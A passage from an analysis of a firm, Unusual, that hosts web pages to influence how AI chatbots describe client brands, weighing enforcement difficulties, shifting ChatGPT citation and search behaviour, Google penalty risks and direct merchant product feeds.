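The row on weaknesses has the vaguest rules, and *SafeGEO* suggests that leaving weaknesses out misleads models at least as much as lying does. Regulators will also struggle to spot these omissions, because a page that leaves something out looks like any other product page. Google has trouble with enforcement too. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, describes a Cornell Tech paper on why manipulation is hard to stop at the source.

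### If the platforms change their rules

AI companies can hurt a firm like Unusual without accusing it of anything. Crowe (2026) reports in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90 percent while their Google rankings stayed stable. A client that had spent six months getting into those publications could have lost much of the benefit with no warning and nobody to appeal to.

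ChatGPT has also begun to limit some of its searches to sites it already treats as reliable. In *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, Ray (2026) interprets this as a way to reduce spam. It could also exclude a young company's website, even if its claims are honest. If AI companies began requiring several independent sources before their models named an unfamiliar brand, as Kriplani suggests, real press coverage would become more valuable than it is now, and the pages Unusual hosts for its clients less so. Unusual could adapt by selling more advice on outside media, but that work is slower and its results are less certain.

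Any Google penalty would fall on the client's website, which hosts the AI pages. Google may also remove more of a site from its results if the owner keeps breaking the rules through new subdomains. A client that let a vendor publish hundreds of thin pages would risk its ordinary search traffic for the much smaller traffic from chatbots.

Brands may soon be able to make the simplest corrections without an outside firm. ChatGPT already receives product data from shops that use Shopify, and OpenAI lets other merchants apply to send their own. A direct feed would fix a wrong price more reliably than a web page could. But it wouldn't settle whether a payroll product suits large employers, so Unusual would be left with trying to change judgments like that one. That work is worth more to its clients and much easier to abuse.
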